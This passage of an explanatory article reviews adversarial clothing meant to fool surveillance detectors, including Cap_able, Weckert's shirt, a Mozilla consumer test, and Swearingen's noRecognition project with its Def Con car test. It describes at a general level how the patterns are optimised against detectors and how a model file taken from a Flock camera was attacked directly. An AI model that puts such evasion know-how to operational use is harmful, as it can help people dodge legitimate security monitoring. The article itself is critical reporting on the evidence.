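Rachele Didero patented a method with the Politecnico di Milano and developed it into the Italian label Cap_able with Federica Busani. Their Manifesto Collection of sweaters, hoodies, T-shirts and trousers has swirling patterns in strong colours, meant to make software report a dog, a zebra or a giraffe where the wearer is standing. Thys and colleagues saw a similar effect when one of their squares came out looking like a teddy bear. Whether being detected as an animal helps the wearer depends on how the operator handles animal detections, since a camera that sends alerts for dogs will also send one for a wearer it detects as a dog.

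Cap_able tests its clothes with YOLO, which doesn't quite match the company's stated purpose. Didero told the Mozilla Foundation's reviewer that the company gives priority to technology that collects biometric data in real time, because it is the most harmful to human rights. YOLO finds objects but doesn't identify anyone. Hiding a person from it prevents a face search only in systems that look for faces inside the box of a detected person. A system that runs a face detector on the whole image would be unaffected.

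According to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, the face-recognition company NtechLab replied that its technology works anyway. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it is no stronger evidence than the designer's claim.

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed the Digital Camouflage shirt after police installed cameras outside Kotbusser Tor, a busy subway stop. These were the city's first police-run cameras with object-recognition software. Weckert argues against such cameras, saying they can detect someone lying on the ground, which could bring the police to a homeless person.

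In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes a demonstration of a shirt with blurry, flower-like blobs of green and pink. The demonstration used a camera connected to a large screen, and the software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He repeated this with the same result.

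This shows that the shirt can affect at least one detector in one place. But the reporter held it up instead of wearing it, so the test was closer to the 2019 test with the cardboard square than to one with a worn garment. A shirt held in front of the chest also covers the arms and much of the torso. An ordinary shirt would have to be held up in the same way to separate the effect of the print from the effect of covering the body.

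### A walk past a home security camera

The Mozilla Foundation's review is one of the few tests of commercial garments by someone who doesn't sell them. The reviewer, a journalist in Paris, collected clothes from five brands: AntiAI Clothing, Yelo Pomelo, Cap_able, Oogaly and RiotAssembly. She set up a home security camera from Imou, a common consumer brand in Europe, to alert her phone whenever it detected a human. She then walked past it in ordinary clothes and again in each product.

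The camera sent no alert when she wore any of the four Yelo Pomelo products or any of the AntiAI Clothing garments. The review gives no separate results for the other three brands, and it leaves out the number of walks, the distance and the light. Many home cameras pause between alerts, so a second walk soon after the first might go unreported whatever she wore. The infrared glasses did set off an alert in the same series, which suggests that the camera was still reporting people, but a walk in a loud ordinary shirt would have been a better check.

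The same clothes that worked against the first program didn't hide the wearer from a second. The reviewer had trained this one to recognise human poses using Google's Teachable Machine, a simple web tool for training models. Such programs detect the arrangement of the body's joints, which the garments didn't disrupt.

Prices ran from $8 for a medical mask by AntiAI Clothing to $770 for the most expensive Cap_able garment. Yelo Pomelo reported 3,400 sales on Etsy in six years, though not all of its products are meant to confuse software.

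### How noRecognition makes its patterns

Bill Swearingen's noRecognition, unveiled at the Def Con security conference in August 2026, is closer to the research groups' methods than any of these projects. Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City and the founder of SIXCYBER, told Wilmore (2026, *No Recognition*) that he started after he considered attending a protest and worried that cameras could be used to list the people who went.

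The central procedure is trial and error:

1. The program takes a picture of a person in plain clothes and notes what the detector reports.
2. It replaces the clothes with a generated pattern and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
3. It runs the detector again.
4. If the detector still finds the person, the program changes the pattern and tries again.

A reinforcement learning model makes the changes, learning from rewards which kinds of pattern tend to succeed. Swearingen calls this teaching it "how to paint". Such a model needs only the detector's output, whereas the 2019 method must trace how every pixel affects the score. The project seems to use both approaches. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the research on hamradio.my, describes one group of computers that works backwards through the detectors and another that searches by reward.

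*The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) recounts that Swearingen's early attempts, shirts covered in text or in dozens of human faces, failed before he arrived at dense geometric noise. The finished patterns are mostly repeating tiles, which keep working after a tailor cuts the fabric. They must also be printed at the right size, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026).

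Swearingen reports 31.7 million tests, or about one per second when averaged over the year he spent on the project. The work would have taken about seven years on his home computer, but a machine from a Kansas City start-up programme cut that to three months. All the tests took place on a computer, so the number measures how widely the program searched, not how well a shirt works. The best of millions of patterns will also owe part of its score to luck with the pictures used to select it. Scoring the winning pattern on people who weren't in those pictures corrects for this, and according to the blog, the project does so.

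### The eleven models

In June 2026 the project tested its patterns on ten models, and by August on eleven. The blog lists them:

| Purpose | Models |
|---|---|
| Finding people | YOLOv8n, YOLOv5s, two versions of SSD, and a YOLOv5 detector taken from a deployed camera |
| Finding faces | InsightFace, RetinaFace and two versions of MTCNN |
| Identifying faces | ArcFace and FaceNet |

Only the first five could hide a wearer in the sense that most research on adversarial clothing uses.

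Some coverage says the eleven algorithms include the software behind Flock number-plate readers, Axon police body cameras and the face-search company Clearview AI. TechSpot more carefully describes them as open-source algorithms that include software in systems "associated with" those companies. The blog's list names no Axon or Clearview product. If the list is right, the results for those two companies come from similar public models, and the companies' own systems may behave differently.

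Using the detector from a deployed camera is a real advance on most academic work. Swearingen extracted a model file from a Flock camera. The file, which rawveg names as flock_yoloV5.tflite, is in a format designed for small devices and appears to be the eleventh model. Swearingen could inspect the detector's weights and attack the actual program instead of relying on a pattern made for a public detector to transfer to it. This advantage applies only to cameras that run the same version of the file.

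The project also scores each pattern against a plain black panel of the same size, a stricter control than some academic papers use. Few sellers of anti-surveillance clothing publish any tests.

### What the simulations found

| Detector | Not detected, in simulation |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5 taken from a deployed camera | 61.7% (148 of 240) |
| Public YOLOv5 | 90% |
| Face detection | 86% |

These figures come from the project's own dashboard, as reported by *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming*, Assodigitale and the blog. The dashboard labels nearly all of its numbers as digital, with printing and camera both simulated, and lists tests with real fabric, ink and lenses as a later phase. The threshold was 0.25, which is strict for this field. In an example on the project's website, the detector finds a person in a normal T-shirt with a confidence of 0.89 but does not detect the same person in a printed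 garment.

In the most realistic of the three cases, the detector still found the person in 92 of 240 pictures, so it missed them in 62%. If the pictures were independent, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 55% to 68%. The two YOLOv5 detectors belong to the same family and Swearingen had the weights of both, yet their rates differ by 28 points. Success on a public detector is therefore a poor guide to success on the detector inside a camera.

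The 61.7% is also reported without the black panel's score on the same pictures, so it is unclear how much of it is due to the pattern. This comparison matters most for the face results, because the clothing range includes a neck gaiter, and a plain black one pulled over the nose and mouth would hide half the face from any software.

Swearingen says he has beaten all eleven models, but he did so one at a time with different patterns, and according to the dashboard no single pattern beats them all. He told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model is a solved problem for him and that he is now looking for one pattern that works on many. Until he finds it, a wearer has to guess which software a camera is running, as the academic results on transfer would suggest.

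### The car at Def Con

In the first public test in front of a real camera, on 7 August 2026, Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera in Las Vegas. According to the project, the camera recorded the car but raised no alert. Swearingen told reporters that he had proved the pattern effective, but also that the wheels were a problem.

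The project has not published the camera's alert logs, which matter because a Flock camera works in several stages. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) summarises a report by *Wired* and *404 Media*, based on data that a group copied from a camera it had torn down. When something moves into view, the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 pictures at different exposures. Software on the device then looks for vehicles, people, bicycles and plates, and records a position and confidence score for each one. Flock's servers read the plate later.

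A wrapped car therefore has to go undetected in a long series of pictures. The pattern also left the number plate uncovered because hiding it would be illegal. Even if the software missed the car, it may have found the plate, cropped it and sent it on. The logs would record whether that happened.

The demonstration is even weaker evidence that a patterned hoodie would work. A car's panels are much larger than a shirt, they are rigid, so the print never creases, and no arm swings across them. The test does suggest that a pattern printed in real ink and seen in daylight through a real lens can still affect a working camera, which the simulations could not establish.

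### Eleven hundred backers

Swearingen opened a Kickstarter campaign in the week of the conference, asking for $5,000 to pay for fabric, cameras and computing. It passed $40,000 within the first weeks and $130,000 by the end of August, when he appeared on the Shared Security Podcast episode *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. On 4 September, a day before it closed, it had raised $194,103 from 1,138 people, or about $171 each. Backers could choose from a neck gaiter, a T-shirt, a sweatshirt, stickers and patches.

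Those backers ordered the clothes before the project had published any figures on how often wearers go undetected. The project planned to make 50 of each item and generate a separate pattern for each buyer. With more than a thousand backers, Swearingen presumably had to make more than 50 of some items. Individual patterns make it harder for camera companies to train their detectors against the whole range at once. But a good result for one hoodie is only weak evidence that another will work, because their prints differ.

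Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet for the same reason. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from testing the patterns. It also doesn't last long once someone wears a pattern in the street, because cameras photograph it every day.

### Whether to rely on the clothes

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) likes the idea but worries that the clothes are mostly "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that people have no reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and that even a garment that passes a test may fail after the next software update. He quotes a commentator named Bell, who says that "none of these products are tried and tested" and that many surveillance systems can cope with a little resistance.

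Bell's statement goes slightly too far, since the Mozilla Foundation's reviewer did try several products and many of them worked on her camera. But one walk past one camera is not the kind of testing Schneier has in mind. The academic tests are much larger, but they measure the researchers' own garments rather than the ones on sale. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of research on physical attacks, criticises the academic tests on people too, and examines why they include so few kinds of people. It warns that poor testing can do harm, especially to minorities who already face discrimination. Swearingen has partly answered this criticism by saying that his simulations include different ages, races and body types.

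People may take more risks because they trust the clothes. Someone who would otherwise stay away from a protest, or wear a mask to it, may go barefaced in a patterned hoodie. If the pattern fails, the cameras log them like anyone else. Even if it works, their face is on the recording, and a face search can identify them later.

Several makers and supporters reply that the clothes are meant to be noticed. Cap_able says it wants to open a discussion about the misuse of biometric cameras. According to the Mozilla Foundation's review, advocates say that awareness is central to their interest in the clothes, while critics say that the clothes are better at raising awareness than at changing the status quo. Bell doubts the technology but also values the clothes as "a visible sign of resistance".

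This defence works for a $770 sweater that its owner wears to start conversations, but not for noRecognition, which is meant to let people "opt out of being tracked". Swearingen told Wilmore that he wanted a scarf so ordinary that someone sitting next to the wearer would have no idea what it was for. A garment like that makes no public statement, so it has to be judged by whether it hides people. Swearingen acknowledges some limits, including that wearers will still appear on video.

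The looks Harvey designed worked on the face detectors of 2010, and he now tells people not to count on them. The same will probably happen to printed shirts, though not everywhere at once. Srugim notes that updating millions of installed cameras is complicated and expensive, so an old pattern could keep working on outdated cameras long after it stops working on newer software, but the wearer can't tell which cameras are outdated.

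### What the law forbids

The clearest rule is against obscuring a car's number plate. Bitdefender notes in its report on the Yaris that this is illegal. Gizmodo describes the reflective sprays and plate covers that drivers discuss online as "almost always illegal", but neither source mentions a law against patterned shirts.

Laws on face coverings may apply to some anti-surveillance fashion. France has banned face coverings in public places since 2011, with exceptions, and Germany restricts disguises at demonstrations. A printed shirt leaves the face bare, so a police officer can still identify the wearer by their face. A neck gaiter pulled up over the nose is a face covering whatever is printed on it. CV Dazzle makeup is a less clear case, and a court might have to decide whether makeup that hides a face from software but not from people counts as a disguise.

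One argument for banning adversarial clothing is that it helps criminals, and Srugim suggests that hostile people could use it to avoid detection at sensitive sites. Swearingen answers that criminals can already wear masks. A ban would also be hard to write. The AdvCaT print looks like store-bought camouflage, so a law couldn't define the clothes by their appearance. If it defined them by their effect on a detector, the same shirt might be legal under one camera and illegal under another, and its status might change when the detector was updated. If the law depended on the wearer's intention, prosecutors would have to prove what the wearer knew about the shirt.

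The European Union has restricted the cameras instead. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from identifying people remotely in real time from biometric data in public places, except in a fixed list of cases. The prohibition probably doesn't cover the kind of camera Weckert's shirt is aimed at, which only detects that a person is present or lying on the ground and doesn't identify anyone.
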